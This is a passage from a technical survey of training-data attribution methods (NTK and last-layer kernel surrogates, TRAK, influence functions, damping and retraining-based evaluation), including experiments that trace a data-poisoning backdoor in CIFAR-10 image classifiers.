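| Trace NTK, unnormalized | 0.658 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Projected trace NTK | 0.737 | 0.77 | 0.800 | 0.61 |
| Projected pseudo-NTK | 0.407 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Multi-layer embedding | 0.768 | **0.80** | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Last layer | 0.630 | 0.73 | 0.52 | **0.91** |

The trace NTK has the highest τ on both tasks, but its lead over the embedding kernel on ResNet18 is tiny and comes from a single network. Judged by shared errors, the last-layer kernel imitates BERT best, and the trace NTK is among the worst.

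Accuracy can't distinguish the kernels, since every surrogate in the table came within 0.6 percentage points of its network. Similarly, in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) found that in kernel regression, a kernel that doesn't account for training gave prediction errors very close to those of the NTK.

According to the paper's appendix, every kernel in the table is normalized except the one labeled otherwise. Normalization therefore can't explain why the trace NTK beats the last layer, because both are normalized. It does matter when comparing these results with other work, such as that of Tsai and colleagues, who used unnormalized kernels. Without normalization, the trace NTK scores about the same as the normalized last layer on both tasks.

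The last-layer kernel's low τ needs another explanation, because this kernel should be able to reproduce the network's logits exactly. The network's logit for class c is w_c·φ(x). With 50,000 training images and a few hundred activations, w_c is almost certainly a weighted sum of the training images' activations, so a kernel model with those weights and the raw last-layer kernel reproduces every logit.

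Normalization makes this copy inexact because it divides all of a test image's logits by the length of φ(x). The predicted class stays the same, but the confidence changes. Suppose two images each have logits of 6 and 2, but their feature vectors have lengths 2 and 4. The network gives the predicted class a probability of 98% for both images. Normalization shrinks the gap between the logits from 4 to 2 for the first image and to 1 for the second, so the probabilities fall to 88% and 73%. This fits the BERT results, where the last-layer surrogate makes nearly the same mistakes as the network but orders the confidences differently.

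The results also depend on whether the surrogates are fitted to the labels or to the network's outputs. Switching from labels to outputs lowered the trace NTK's τ on ResNet18 from 0.776 to 0.442, left the last layer's at 0.629 and raised the projected pseudo-NTK's to 0.671. On BERT, the trace NTK still had a higher τ than the last layer, 0.50 against 0.38. A well-trained network's outputs on its training data nearly match the labels, so the large fall on ResNet18 suggests that the results are sensitive to the details of the fit.

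A τ of 0.5 can also arise without imitation. In a thought experiment from the paper's appendix, two independent classifiers are nearly always right. Ranking the test inputs by each model's probability for one fixed class gives a τ of about 0.5, because both models separate the two classes. The main results use the probability of the correct class, which should weaken this effect, but inputs that are hard for any classifier would still raise the correlation.

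### Tracing a backdoor

A *backdoor* is a hidden trigger that makes a network give the answer an attacker chose. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square in a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and labeled them all as deer. The trained network then classified nearly every test image with a yellow square as a deer.

For each test image, with or without the square, they found the five most similar training images and flagged the test image if at least three of the five were poisoned. *Precision* is the share of flagged images that had the square, and *recall* is the share of images with the square that were flagged.

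| Kernel | Precision | Recall | τ on poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace NTK | 99.99% | 100.00% | 0.569 |
| Trace NTK, unnormalized | 99.99% | 99.97% | 0.125 |
| Projected pseudo-NTK | 99.99% | 100.00% | 0.665 |
| Multi-layer embedding | 99.71% | 100.00% | 0.261 |
| Last layer | 1.65% | 50.61% | 0.454 |

The embedding kernel did almost as well as the gradient kernels, so using several layers may matter more than using gradients. A yellow square is easy to detect in the early layers, and the embedding kernel is sensitive to background colors.

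The test also used only similarity, not the fitted weights, so it didn't test the scores that are supposed to explain decisions. Kernels that imitated the network better weren't consistently better at tracing. The unnormalized trace NTK had the lowest τ on poisoned images but still traced them almost perfectly.

The last-layer figures probably reflect an error in the calculation or the fit. The clean and poisoned test sets had 10,000 images each, so a recall of 50.61% means that 5,061 poisoned images were correctly flagged. Even if every clean image had also been flagged, precision would be 34%, so the figure of 1.65% is impossible. The last-layer surrogate's accuracy on poisoned images was also 81 percentage points below the network's, although the network computes its "deer" predictions from exactly these activations with a linear formula.

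A later backdoor experiment gave the opposite result. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, using a different 3 × 3 black-and-white trigger pattern for each class. For each poisoned test image, they checked how many of the 50 training images with the same trigger appeared among the 50 highest-ranked. Ranking by last-layer cosine similarity found 98.5% of them, while ranking by the inner product of loss gradients found 1.0%, no better than random.

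The random ranking found 1.1%, which suggests that each search covered about 5,000 candidates, or one class. The last layer therefore seems to have separated poisoned images from clean ones with the same label, even though its features tend to cluster by class. The gradients' failure isn't direct evidence against the NTK, because loss gradients include the derivative that shrinks as the network fits an example.

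### Attribution spread over thousands of images

In every decision that Engel and colleagues plotted for the trace NTK, the logit was the sum of many small contributions, and no small group of training images dominated. Suppose 5,000 training images of dogs contribute to the logit for "dog". The top five add 0.01 each, and the rest add 0.002 each. The total is about 10, and the top five supply only 0.05, or about 0.5%. The researchers conclude that showing only the highest-scoring images can mislead.

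Negative contributions can mislead a reader in the same way. The network and the surrogate both misclassified an inflatable boat as a frog. In the surrogate, the training cats supported "cat" more strongly than the frogs supported "frog", but images from other classes lowered the "cat" logit so much that "frog" scored higher. A reader shown only the strongest supporting images would have seen cats, which don't explain why the answer was "frog".

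How widely the scores spread depends partly on how the surrogate is built. The researchers attribute the wide spread to cosine normalization, since the unnormalized kernels gave much narrower distributions for most of the training images. The fitting method also matters. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) replaced the last layer with a *support vector machine*, a classifier that gives nonzero weight only to training examples near or beyond the edge of its decision boundary. Its explanations are sparse by design, and a setting controls how sparse. The number of examples in an explanation therefore doesn't show how many the network itself relied on.

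### Why matching predictions is not enough

Two kernel models can make the same prediction but change differently when a training example is removed. For example, two models might both predict 1 for a test image, using two training images that each have a target of 1. In the first model, all three images have a kernel value of 1 with each other, so removing either training image leaves the prediction unchanged. In the second, the training images have a kernel value of 0 with each other and ½ with the test image. Each contributes ½ to the prediction, so removing one halves it.

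Shin and colleagues proved a general version of this for *Data Shapley* values, which average an example's effect on performance over many subsets of the training data. They constructed cases in which an approximate kernel almost always preserves the full-data prediction exactly, yet gets some examples' values badly wrong. Similarly, when they used BERT on movie reviews, two ways of compressing the kernel had similar prediction errors, but one gave much less accurate values. A small error in the kernel guarantees a small error in the values, so comparing kernels is safer than comparing predictions.

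Deleting a training image's term from a surrogate built at the final parameters, or even refitting the surrogate without that image, doesn't remove the image's influence on the kernel. The kernel is computed from the network's features, which changed when the network trained on the image.

Fine-tuning makes it possible to avoid this problem. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) computes the NTK at the pretrained weights, before any training on the fine-tuning examples. It then repeats the kernel regression for each subset of those examples instead of fine-tuning again. The removed examples cannot have affected this kernel, but the method assumes that fine-tuning barely changes it.

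A model can also agree closely with a network's predictions and still miss much of what makes the network accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted a linear model to a network's predictions of medical insurance costs. The linear model explained 92% of the variation in those predictions but only 67% of the variation in the actual costs. The network explained 87% of the variation in the actual costs, and an ordinary linear regression on the same data explained 78%.

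Kernel models also imitate networks poorly on unusual inputs. Engel and colleagues trained networks to tell 1s from 7s and fitted support vector machines using the networks' NTKs. Small pixel changes designed to cause errors fooled the kernel models much more easily than they fooled the networks.

### Gaussian processes and the loss of information

The surrogate used by Tailor and colleagues answers a question about removal directly. They treat the network's output as uncertain and ask how much more uncertain it would be without certain training examples. Their model is a *Gaussian process*, in which the kernel gives the covariance between the outputs for any two inputs. They use the final NTK. After training on a dataset D, the variance that remains at a test input x is

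v(x) = K(x, x) − kᵀ(K_D + σ²I)⁻¹k.

Here k lists the kernel values between x and the training examples, K_D holds the values among the training examples, and σ² is the assumed noise in the labels. The score for a group of examples is

½ log(variance without the group / variance with all the data).

Unlike most attribution scores, this one doesn't treat a group's effect as the sum of its members' effects. Suppose the training set consists of two copies of the same image. The kernel value is 0.8 between each copy and the test image, and 1 between any image and itself, and σ² is 0.36. Removing one copy gives a score of 0.07, but removing both gives 0.39, far more than twice as much.

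Labels don't appear in the formula, so the score doesn't show whether an example supports or opposes a decision. This makes it a poor way to explain why a network chose "5" over "1", although it can find the examples that the choice depends on.

In the backdoor experiment, this score found all the relevant training images, and a faster approximation found 97.4%. The approximation's first choice is the training image whose NTK value with the test image has the largest absolute value. Gradients of the output therefore contained the information that the product of loss gradients missed. The two methods also scale and compress gradients differently, but the result again suggests that the fading loss derivative is responsible.

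The researchers also took test examples that the network classified correctly, removed the highest-ranked training examples with the same label, retrained the network, and counted how many of those test examples it then got wrong. On CIFAR-10, where they removed between 200 and 1,200 images, using their scores to choose the images caused the most errors, with TRAK close behind. Their scores also caused the most errors on a set of clothing images, by a clear margin. On a text task with BERT, an approximate influence function caused more errors than their scores when few examples were removed. Limiting the candidates to one label helps a method that ignores labels, so the test doesn't show how well such a method would rank a whole training set.

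### What cosine normalization changes

Tailor and colleagues also work out how cosine normalization changes influence functions. RelatIF, an earlier method, uses this normalization to stop mislabeled examples and outliers from dominating every explanation. When the model has a single output, dividing the loss gradient ℓ′(z)g(z) by its length cancels the magnitude of ℓ′(z), so an example no longer gets a larger score just because the model fits it badly.

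The normalized score still depends on the label through the sign of ℓ′(z), because dividing by the length removes only the absolute value of ℓ′(z). The paper's conclusion that the score doesn't depend on the label at all is therefore slightly too strong. Normalizing has much the same effect on the weights as dropping the factor 1 − p, as Yu and colleagues did.

Normalization also favors different examples than the Gaussian-process score does. Suppose two training images have the same remaining covariance with the test image, 0.2, but remaining variances of 0.1 and 0.6. Cosine normalization divides the covariance by the square root of each image's variance, which gives 0.63 and 0.26. It also divides both values by the square root of the test image's variance, which doesn't change their order. For a single example, the Gaussian-process score increases with 0.2²/(σ² − variance). With σ² = 1,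 this gives 0.044 and 0.10, so the Gaussian-process score ranks the second image higher, while cosine normalization ranks the first higher.

A high remaining variance means that the other training images provide little information about that image. The Gaussian-process score therefore favors images that no others can replace, while cosine normalization favors typical ones. Typical images may be easier for a person to recognize as relevant, but they are poor candidates for a deletion test because other images can replace them.

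*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) chose cosine similarity between gradients for the first of these reasons. It highlights the parts of a training image that make it helpful or harmful for a test image, and it needed training images that make sense to people. It based the choice on earlier tests, which check that the scores depend on the trained parameters and that the top-ranked image shares the test image's class and subclass. A kernel can pass all these tests without predicting the effect of retraining.

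## Replacing gradients with last-layer features in TRAK

Park and colleagues' method, TRAK, replaces the network with a simpler model, as Engel and colleagues did, but they evaluated it by retraining. They then replaced TRAK's gradients with last-layer features and kept the rest of the method the same, so we can compare the two kernels directly by LDS.

### Turning the network into a logistic regression

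Let f(z) be the log-odds that the network gives to the correct class of example z, also called the *margin*. With any number of classes, the usual cross-entropy loss equals log(1 + e^(−f)), which is the loss of a two-class logistic regression. The margin of a real network is not linear in the parameters, so TRAK replaces it with a linear approximation around the final parameters θ*:

f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + g(z)·(θ − θ*),

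where g(z) is the gradient of the margin at θ*. The approximate model is a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients instead of pixels. Statisticians have had a good formula since 1981 for how the output of a logistic regression changes when one training example is missing.

This regression has one input per network parameter, often millions in all, so TRAK compresses each gradient to k numbers with a random matrix P. The compressed gradient is φ(z) = Pᵀg(z). If Φ is the matrix whose rows are the compressed gradients of the training examples, the score from one network is

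score of example i for test example z = (1 − pᵢ) · φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(xᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of example i's correct class. The matrix ΦᵀΦ is the covariance of the compressed gradients, apart from centering and scale. The weight 1 − pᵢ is never negative, because each margin is measured for the example's own label. In the digit classifier, the margin of a training 1 is −f, so the sign that used to be in its weight is now in the kernel.

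TRAK repeats the calculation for many networks, each trained on a random half of the data. It averages the kernel values and the weights separately, then multiplies the two averages. An optional last step shrinks all the scores toward zero and sets small ones to zero. This step helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on two-class tasks.

The inverse matrix in TRAK's kernel divides credit among training images with similar compressed gradients. Suppose three training images have the compressed gradient (1, 0), a fourth has (0, 1), and the test image has (1, 1). The plain inner product with the test image is 1 for all four. ΦᵀΦ is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, so TRAK's kernel values are 1/3 for each of the first three images and 1 for the fourth. Weighted by these values, the training images' compressed gradients add up to the test image's, and no other weights that achieve this have a smaller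 sum of squares.

### Random projection

The entries of P are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The product of a coordinate of φ(x) and the same coordinate of φ(z) has expected value g(x)·g(z), because the products of different random entries average out to zero. The mean of these products over all k coordinates therefore estimates the inner product. For two unrelated gradients of length 1, the typical error is 1/√k, or about 0.016 when k is 4,000. Guarantees for the worst pair are much looser. For a similar projection with k = 4,096 and 100,000 examples, *Traceprop* calculates that the error for any pair is very likely to be below about 0.21.

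The projection matrix would take up more than a terabyte for a model with 300 million parameters and k = 1,024, so the TRAK software generates the matrix's random entries as needed instead of storing them.

A larger k preserves the gradients more accurately, but on CIFAR-2 (the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10), the LDS rose with k up to a point and then fell. Park and colleagues suggest that compression also acts as regularization. The small example above suggests why. When k is far below the number of training images, many combinations of training vectors add up to the test vector, and TRAK uses the one with the smallest coefficients. As k approaches the number of images, fewer combinations remain, and even the one with the smallest coefficients may need large values that depend on tiny differences between gradients.

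### An influence kernel under another name

TRAK stands for "Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel", where the *after kernel* is the NTK after training. The paper's tables label the full gradients "eNTK", for *empirical NTK*. The inner product φ(x)·φ(z) approximates the after kernel, but TRAK computes its scores with an inverse matrix between the two vectors.

That makes the kernel an influence kernel. Apart from scale, ΦᵀΦ is the Gauss-Newton matrix G described earlier, computed from compressed gradients and without the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). TRAK also uses no damping, because compression leaves fewer features than training examples, so ΦᵀΦ is normally invertible. Park and colleagues point out this second derivation, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* groups TRAK with the methods that use an inverse Hessian.

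### The swap

Park and colleagues compared TRAK with a version that replaces the compressed gradients with the activations feeding the final layer. They averaged each version over 100 networks. They used ResNet-9, a small image network, for CIFAR-2 and CIFAR-10, and BERT for QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question.

| Features | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
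| Gradients for all layers | 0.516 | 0.413 | 0.589 |
| Penultimate-layer activations | 0.198 | 0.120 | 0.195 |

Gradients give an LDS 2.6 to 3.4 times as high as last-layer features do. Since the weights, the averaging and the retrained networks were the same, the difference must come from the features. Each version puts an inverse matrix, computed from its own features, between the feature vectors. The table therefore compares an all-layer influence kernel with a last-layer one, and it does not test the plain NTK or the plain last-layer kernel.

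The number of features also differed, because a small network's penultimate layer has far fewer activations than the thousands of coordinates TRAK keeps. This difference is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, since gradients compressed to only 1,000 numbers still scored 0.308 in another CIFAR-10 experiment.

A missing label factor is harder to rule out. The paper describes the activations as equivalent to the last layer's gradients, but the gradient of a margin also depends on the label. With two classes, the gradient is the activation vector times +1 or −1. Without that sign, a training image of a dog with the same activations as a test image of a cat would count as support for "cat". The paper doesn't mention the sign when it describes the experiment. However, an ordinary influence function for the last layer, which includes the sign, scored 0.19 on QNLI, almost the same as the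 0.195 in the table. For CIFAR-10, where the factor is a vector with ten entries, the paper reports no such comparison.

Park and colleagues take the larger gap on CIFAR-10 as a hint that the last layer will fall further behind on more complex tasks. But the gap is largest on CIFAR-10 only when measured as a ratio, and the largest difference is on QNLI, which has two classes.

When TRAK uses all layers, some may deserve more weight than others. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* learned a separate weight for each group of parameters, which raised TRAK's LDS for an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The improvement persisted even when random noise in the layers' scores was at least ten times as large as the scores.

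### What the inverse matrix contributes

Another set of experiments changed one part of TRAK at a time on CIFAR-2, with k = 2,000.

| Change | LDS |
|---|---|
| None | 0.499 |
| Multiply weight and kernel for each network, then average | 0.416 |
| Put the factor p(1 − p) back into the matrix | 0.403 |
| Leave out the weight 1 − p | 0.391 |
| Leave out the inverse matrix | 0.056 |

Without the inverse matrix, TRAK's kernel is the compressed final NTK, and it loses almost all of its predictive accuracy. The last-layer version with an inverse matrix scored much higher, at 0.198. This test therefore does not support the claim that the plain NTK beats last-layer features.

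*Traceprop* reports an experiment in which the features can't change, because the language model, GPT-2, is frozen and only a final layer is trained to classify the sentiment of movie reviews. Over 500 retraining subsets, TRAK's formula reached an LDS of 0.47, compared with 0.21 for the plain inner product.

These results seem to conflict with those of Tsai and colleagues, who found the final NTK almost as good as the influence kernel on images, whether they used tracked weights or the final derivative. The different tests may explain this. Suppose all the cats share one large gradient component. If a random half of the training set contains more hard-to-classify cats than usual, the plain NTK adds up thousands of scores along that component and predicts a much higher "cat" logit. But the remaining images still keep the network's parameters nearly the same along that direction. Such errors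 can ruin the ranking of random subsets, which is all the LDS measures. A deletion test is easier to pass, because the method only has to find a group of images that matter.

Yu and colleagues improved TRAK on language models by dropping the weight 1 − p. The weight probably helps here because it is averaged over networks trained on different halves of the data. About half of these networks never trained on a given image, so their 1 − p doesn't shrink toward zero. Suppose an image gets p = 0.999 from networks that trained on it and p = 0.9 from the others. The average weight is then about 0.05, or 50 times the weight from a network that trained on the image. In effect, TRAK's weight measures how hard an image is for a network that hasn't seen it. This may also be why averaging the weights separately works better than multiplying first.

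Park and colleagues also ran a deletion test on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they removed the 400 highest-ranked training examples, less than 0.5% of the total, and retrained ten times. The similarity between the image and its caption fell by 0.36 when they removed TRAK's top-ranked examples and by 0.11 when they removed the nearest neighbors in CLIP's embedding space. Removing TracIn's top-ranked examples had no significant effect. The nearest-neighbor ranking also lacks TRAK's weights and inverse matrix, so the features may not be the only reason for its smaller effect.

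### Why many networks help

TRAK does poorly with a single network. On CIFAR-2, its LDS was 0.096 with one network, 0.203 with five and 0.516 with 100. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.271 with 20 networks to 0.413 with 100, and on QNLI from 0.416 with ten to 0.589 with 100. The last-layer version scored 0.006 with one network. The choice of kernel makes a large difference to the 100-network scores in the table, but both kernels give weak forecasts with one network.

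One reason is noise, because averaging the scores cancels much of what is peculiar to each network. Vary and colleagues give a formula for the effect. If the network-specific part of the predictions varies c times as much as the shared part, the correlation with E networks is approximately

(correlation with unlimited networks) / √(1 + c/E).

The formula fits the CIFAR-2 results well. The scores for one and 100 networks imply that c is about 39. With that value, the formula predicts an LDS of 0.205 for five networks, close to the 0.203 that Park and colleagues measured. It also predicts that using more than 100 networks would raise the LDS to no more than about 0.61.

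The random halves also help with duplicate images. When only one copy is removed from the full set, the other can replace it. But about half of the subsets that contain one copy lack the other, so the first copy matters in those subsets, and averaging over subsets gives both copies some credit. Random halves also match the setup of the LDS. The same scores were still predictive, though somewhat less so, when Park and colleagues tested them on subsets with 75% of the data.

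Averaging the kernels of all the networks first and applying the formula once gave an LDS of 0.120 on CIFAR-2, compared with 0.499 for the usual order of applying the formula to each network and then averaging the results. Park and colleagues conclude that a group of kernel models approximates the network better than one model with an averaged kernel. Lost regularization may also contribute to the lower score, because one network supplies a few thousand features for 10,000 training images, while 100 networks together supply far more features than there are images.

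*Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents averaging over networks as a remedy for gradient-based methods in general, not just TRAK. These methods are fast but often fail on non-convex models such as neural networks.

Averaging over 100 networks also changes what the scores explain. They describe what this training procedure usually learns from the data, so they may not explain why one particular network rejected an application, which may depend partly on that network's random initialization. The LDS can't reveal this problem because its targets are also averages over several retrained networks.

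### Many final networks or many checkpoints

Using 100 final networks takes 100 training runs, while using 100 checkpoints from one run takes only that run. Both require 100 sets of gradients, so almost all the extra time for separate networks is training time. This was minor for Park and colleagues on CIFAR-10, where TRAK with 20 networks took 20 minutes on one graphics processor. On ImageNet, 100 networks took about two days. Separate networks have the advantage that anyone with the data and the training code can train them later, whereas nobody can recover checkpoints that a past run didn't save.

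Park and colleagues tested whether checkpoints could replace some of the training runs. On CIFAR-10, they reduced the number of runs while keeping the total at 100 checkpoints.

| Training runs | Checkpoints per run | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.355 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.350 |
| 6 | about 17 | 0.340 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.329 |

Going from 100 runs to five cut training by a factor of 20 and lowered the LDS by only 7%. Five runs with 20 checkpoints each scored higher than the 0.271 for 20 final networks, although the two experiments used projections of different sizes. So checkpoints from one run must differ enough to cancel some of the noise. The experiment used at least five runs, so it doesn't show how well checkpoints from a single run would do.

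TRAK treats these checkpoints as additional networks rather than as a history of training. Unlike TracIn, it doesn't pair the kernel at each checkpoint with the loss derivatives at that checkpoint. Later checkpoints work better. With 100 networks and k = 1,000, stopping every run after one epoch (one pass through the data) gave an LDS of 0.100. This rose to 0.204 after five epochs, 0.265 after ten and 0.308 after 25. Tsai and colleagues found a similar improvement from the initial to the final NTK on CIFAR-10.

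TracIn, which uses checkpoints saved during training, scored only 0.056 on both CIFAR-2 and CIFAR-10, even when averaged over 100 and 20 runs respectively. Using more checkpoints from each run barely helped. TRAK without its inverse matrix also scored 0.056 on CIFAR-2. In these experiments, accounting for curvature at the end of training helped far more than adding earlier checkpoints without it.

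### Noise in the retrained networks

Noise between retraining runs lowers the LDS of even a perfect attribution method, by an amount that can also be calculated. If λ is the ratio of the variance between runs to the variance between subsets, the correlation with R runs per subset is too small by a factor of √(1 + λ/R). With the usual five runs, the ratios that Vary and colleagues measured have the following effects.

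| Task | λ | Share of the true correlation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 77% |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 96% |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 98% |

Their correction needs at least two runs per subset. It estimates the noise variance from the differences between runs on the same subset, then subtracts the part that remains after averaging from the variance of the averaged outputs. Suppose the averages of two runs have a variance of 2.7 and the noise variance of a single run is 3.4. Averaging two runs halves the noise variance to 1.7, so the true variance is 1.0. A measured correlation of 0.30 then becomes 0.30 × √(2.7/1.0), or about 0.49.

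Vary and colleagues follow the training setup of Park and colleagues in their image and BERT experiments, so we can apply the correction to the kernel swap. On CIFAR-10, it raises the score from 0.413 to about 0.54 for gradients and from 0.120 to about 0.16 for last-layer features. On QNLI, the corresponding scores barely rise, reaching about 0.60 and 0.20. Most of the apparent difference in TRAK's accuracy between the two tasks was therefore noise in the test. The advantage of gradients over last-layer features remains, because the correction multiplies both scores by roughly the same factor.

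The same reasoning applies to comparisons between methods. Vary and colleagues tested four methods. TRAK and EK-FAC (an approximate influence function) use only the final checkpoint of each network, SOURCE uses six checkpoints from each run, and TracIn uses five or six. For any one test example, the correction scales all four scores equally, so it can't move a method that uses several checkpoints above one that uses only the last. On WikiText-2, for instance, EK-FAC scored 0.464 using ten networks, measured with five retrainings per subset, and the correction raises this to about 0.48.

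Attribution scores are noisier for some methods than for others, which can change how the methods rank. Single-network TRAK is especially noisy. On CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues needed five TRAK networks to forecast the score of a larger group of networks, while two were enough for the other methods. A fair comparison should therefore state how many networks each method averaged over.

Another source of error is having too few subsets, which biases the Spearman correlation toward zero. Averaging over more test examples doesn't remove this bias. After correcting for it on CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues matched the accuracy of 96 subsets with 32.

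### A score of 0.029

*Traceprop* reports an LDS of 0.029 for TRAK with five checkpoints and a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-2, about a seventh of the 0.203 that Park and colleagues obtained from five networks. The paper doesn't describe the test in detail or explain the result, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

The five checkpoints may have come from a single run and so share much of their noise. But Park and colleagues got 0.096 from one network, so shared noise can't fully explain the low score here. Noisy retraining could lower the score further. If the test used one run per subset and CIFAR-2 is as noisy as CIFAR-10, a score of 0.096 would fall to about 0.06, which is still twice the score here.

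On CIFAR-2, *Traceprop*'s own method scored 0.26 when only the final layer was trainable, 15.7 times its score for a fully trained network. The score for the fully trained network was therefore about 0.017, even lower than TRAK's 0.029. *Traceprop* warns that its method is unsuitable for networks with *batch normalization*, which rescales each image's activations using the other images in the batch, but it recommends TRAK for such networks. Since two different methods both scored near zero, the most likely cause is something in the shared setup, such as very noisy retraining or too few subsets. TRAK's low score is therefore weak evidence against it.

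## Curvature and damping in the influence kernel

TRAK lost almost all of its accuracy on CIFAR-2 without its inverse matrix. The inverse in the influence kernel requires choosing a damping value, λ. This choice can determine which training example ranks first, although damping is usually presented as a technical fix that makes the Hessian invertible.

### How damping changes the ranking

The Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions in parameter space, its *eigenvectors*, each with its own curvature hⱼ. Let aⱼ(x) be the component of the gradient g(x) along direction j. The damped influence kernel is then

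K(x, z) = Σⱼ aⱼ(x)aⱼ(z) / (hⱼ + λ).

The NTK is the same sum without the denominators. Damping has little effect in directions where the curvature is far above λ. Directions with curvature far below λ all get nearly the same multiplier, 1/λ, so the influence kernel weights them almost equally, as the NTK does.

In the earlier example with images A, B and C, the curvatures were 4, 0.25 and 1. With damping, A scores 3/(4 + λ), B scores 1/(0.25 + λ) and C scores 2/(1 + λ).

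| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | **4.00** | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | **2.86** | 1.82 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | **1.00** |
| 10 | **0.21** | 0.10 | 0.18 |

B scores highest when λ is below 0.5, C between 0.5 and 5, and A above 5. When λ is very large, every denominator is close to λ, so multiplying the scores by λ gives approximately the NTK scores of 3, 1 and 2. The final NTK is therefore approximately the influence kernel with very heavy damping, up to a scale factor.

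A small λ gives more weight to directions with low but nonzero curvature. If the Gauss-Newton matrix G has zero curvature along a direction, a small move in that direction doesn't change any training example's logit. The training gradients then have no component along it, so it adds nothing to any score. Among the directions that do contribute, the largest multipliers go to those that slightly affect a few training images.

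Damping also brings back the dependence on units that the inverse Hessian had removed. Suppose we again replace B's parameter with 2v. B's gradient doubles and its curvature rises to 1, so its score becomes 4/(1 + λ). B now ranks first at every λ, although the network computes the same outputs.

People often choose λ by habit. Bae and colleagues used 0.001 for models ranging from logistic regression to a 20-layer image network. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) took their default λ values, which ranged from 0 to 0.01, from the papers that introduced each method.

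The effect of a given λ also depends on the matrix it is added to. Some methods replace G with the *empirical Fisher matrix*, which averages the products of the loss gradients. For a training image with p = 0.99, the empirical Fisher matrix contains the factor (1 − p)² = 0.0001, while G contains p(1 − p) = 0.0099. A λ that damps G lightly could dominate the empirical Fisher matrix.

### Multiplying by the inverse without computing it

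To score training examples for a test input x, we don't need the whole inverse matrix. We need only its product with the test gradient, s = (G + λI)⁻¹g(x). Each training example's score is then its weight times s·g(xᵢ). The vector s is also the minimum of

½ sᵀ(G + λI)s − s·g(x),

so a computer can approach it in steps. Each step needs the product of G with a vector, which software can calculate without storing G.

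The *conjugate gradient* method chooses its steps so that later ones don't undo the progress of earlier ones. It works poorly when products with G are noisy, as they are when computed from small random batches. Accurate products require passes over the whole training set, so people stop early. Wang and colleagues used ten steps by default.

*LiSSA*, which Koh and Liang used, is designed for random batches. It relies on the series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, which holds for numbers between 0 and 2 and has a matrix version. In practice, it repeats the update

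s ← s + α[g(x) − (G + λI)s],

where α is a step size and each update estimates G from a new batch. The step size has to be small enough for the steepest direction, which makes progress in flat directions slow.

Stopping LiSSA early can change the ranking. In the three-image example with λ = 0, α = 0.2 and a starting point of s = 0, A's score has reached its final value of 0.75 after ten updates. C's score is 1.79, close to its final value of 2, but B's is only 1.61, far below its final value of 4, so C ranks first instead of B. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* shows that stopping after J updates has roughly the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. Here that is 0.5, the value at which B and C swap ranks. If λ is set to 0.001 and LiSSA stops too soon, the effective damping is therefore much larger than 0.001.

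*K-FAC* replaces G with a matrix simple enough to invert directly. It assumes that layers don't interact, so each layer has its own block. Within a layer, it assumes that the gradient's two factors, the incoming activations a and the output derivatives s, are independent, so it can store one matrix of averages for each. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters and a curvature block with a trillion entries, but K-FAC's two matrices have only a million entries each.

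The independence assumption can make K-FAC assign high curvature to a flat direction. Suppose a layer has a single parameter. For half the examples a = 2 and s = 0, and for the rest a = 0 and s = 2. The gradient a × s is always zero, so the true curvature is zero. K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of s² and gets 2 × 2 = 4.

*EK-FAC* keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the average squared gradient along each one, which gives the correct answer of zero here. The directions can still be wrong, and EK-FAC also ignores interactions between layers. For convolutional layers, it assumes that derivatives at different positions are uncorrelated and that all positions have the same statistics. The same decomposition works for every test input, which is why Grosse and colleagues could use EK-FAC on large language models. But unlike LiSSA, which gets closer to the right answer the longer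 it runs, EK-FAC has errors that extra computation can't remove.

### Choosing the damping without retraining

Wang and colleagues measured how much such settings matter. They tested TracIn, TRAK, LoGra (another method that compresses gradients), and influence functions with three ways of inverting the Hessian. The models were a small network for handwritten digits, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2, and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. The researchers varied one or two settings at a time and calculated the LDS from 50 retrained models.

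For influence functions with conjugate gradients, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS, a larger effect than many papers report for a new method. The best settings also differed between tasks. Of the epochs tested, parameters from epoch 5 worked best for the digit network but did poorly on CIFAR-2.

The experiments also help explain why TRAK got worse on CIFAR-2 when it kept too many compressed features. With more features, the matrix that TRAK inverts is closer to singular, and TRAK uses no damping by default. When Wang and colleagues tuned the damping, more features led to a higher LDS.

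Tuning these settings takes a lot of compute because checking attribution scores usually means retraining the model on hundreds or thousands of subsets of the training data. By comparison, checking a classifier's settings on held-out images takes seconds. One set of retrained models is enough to test every value of λ, but anyone with the compute to train them has less need for an approximation.

Wang and colleagues therefore propose a way to choose λ from the trained model alone. Let μⱼ be the curvatures of the empirical Fisher matrix, and let cⱼ be the components of the test example's gradient along its directions. For k = 1, 2 and 3, compute

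tₖ = Σⱼ μⱼcⱼ² / (μⱼ + λ)ᵏ,

and then ξ = t₂/√(t₁t₃). Average ξ over some test examples and choose the λ that brings the average closest to 0.5.

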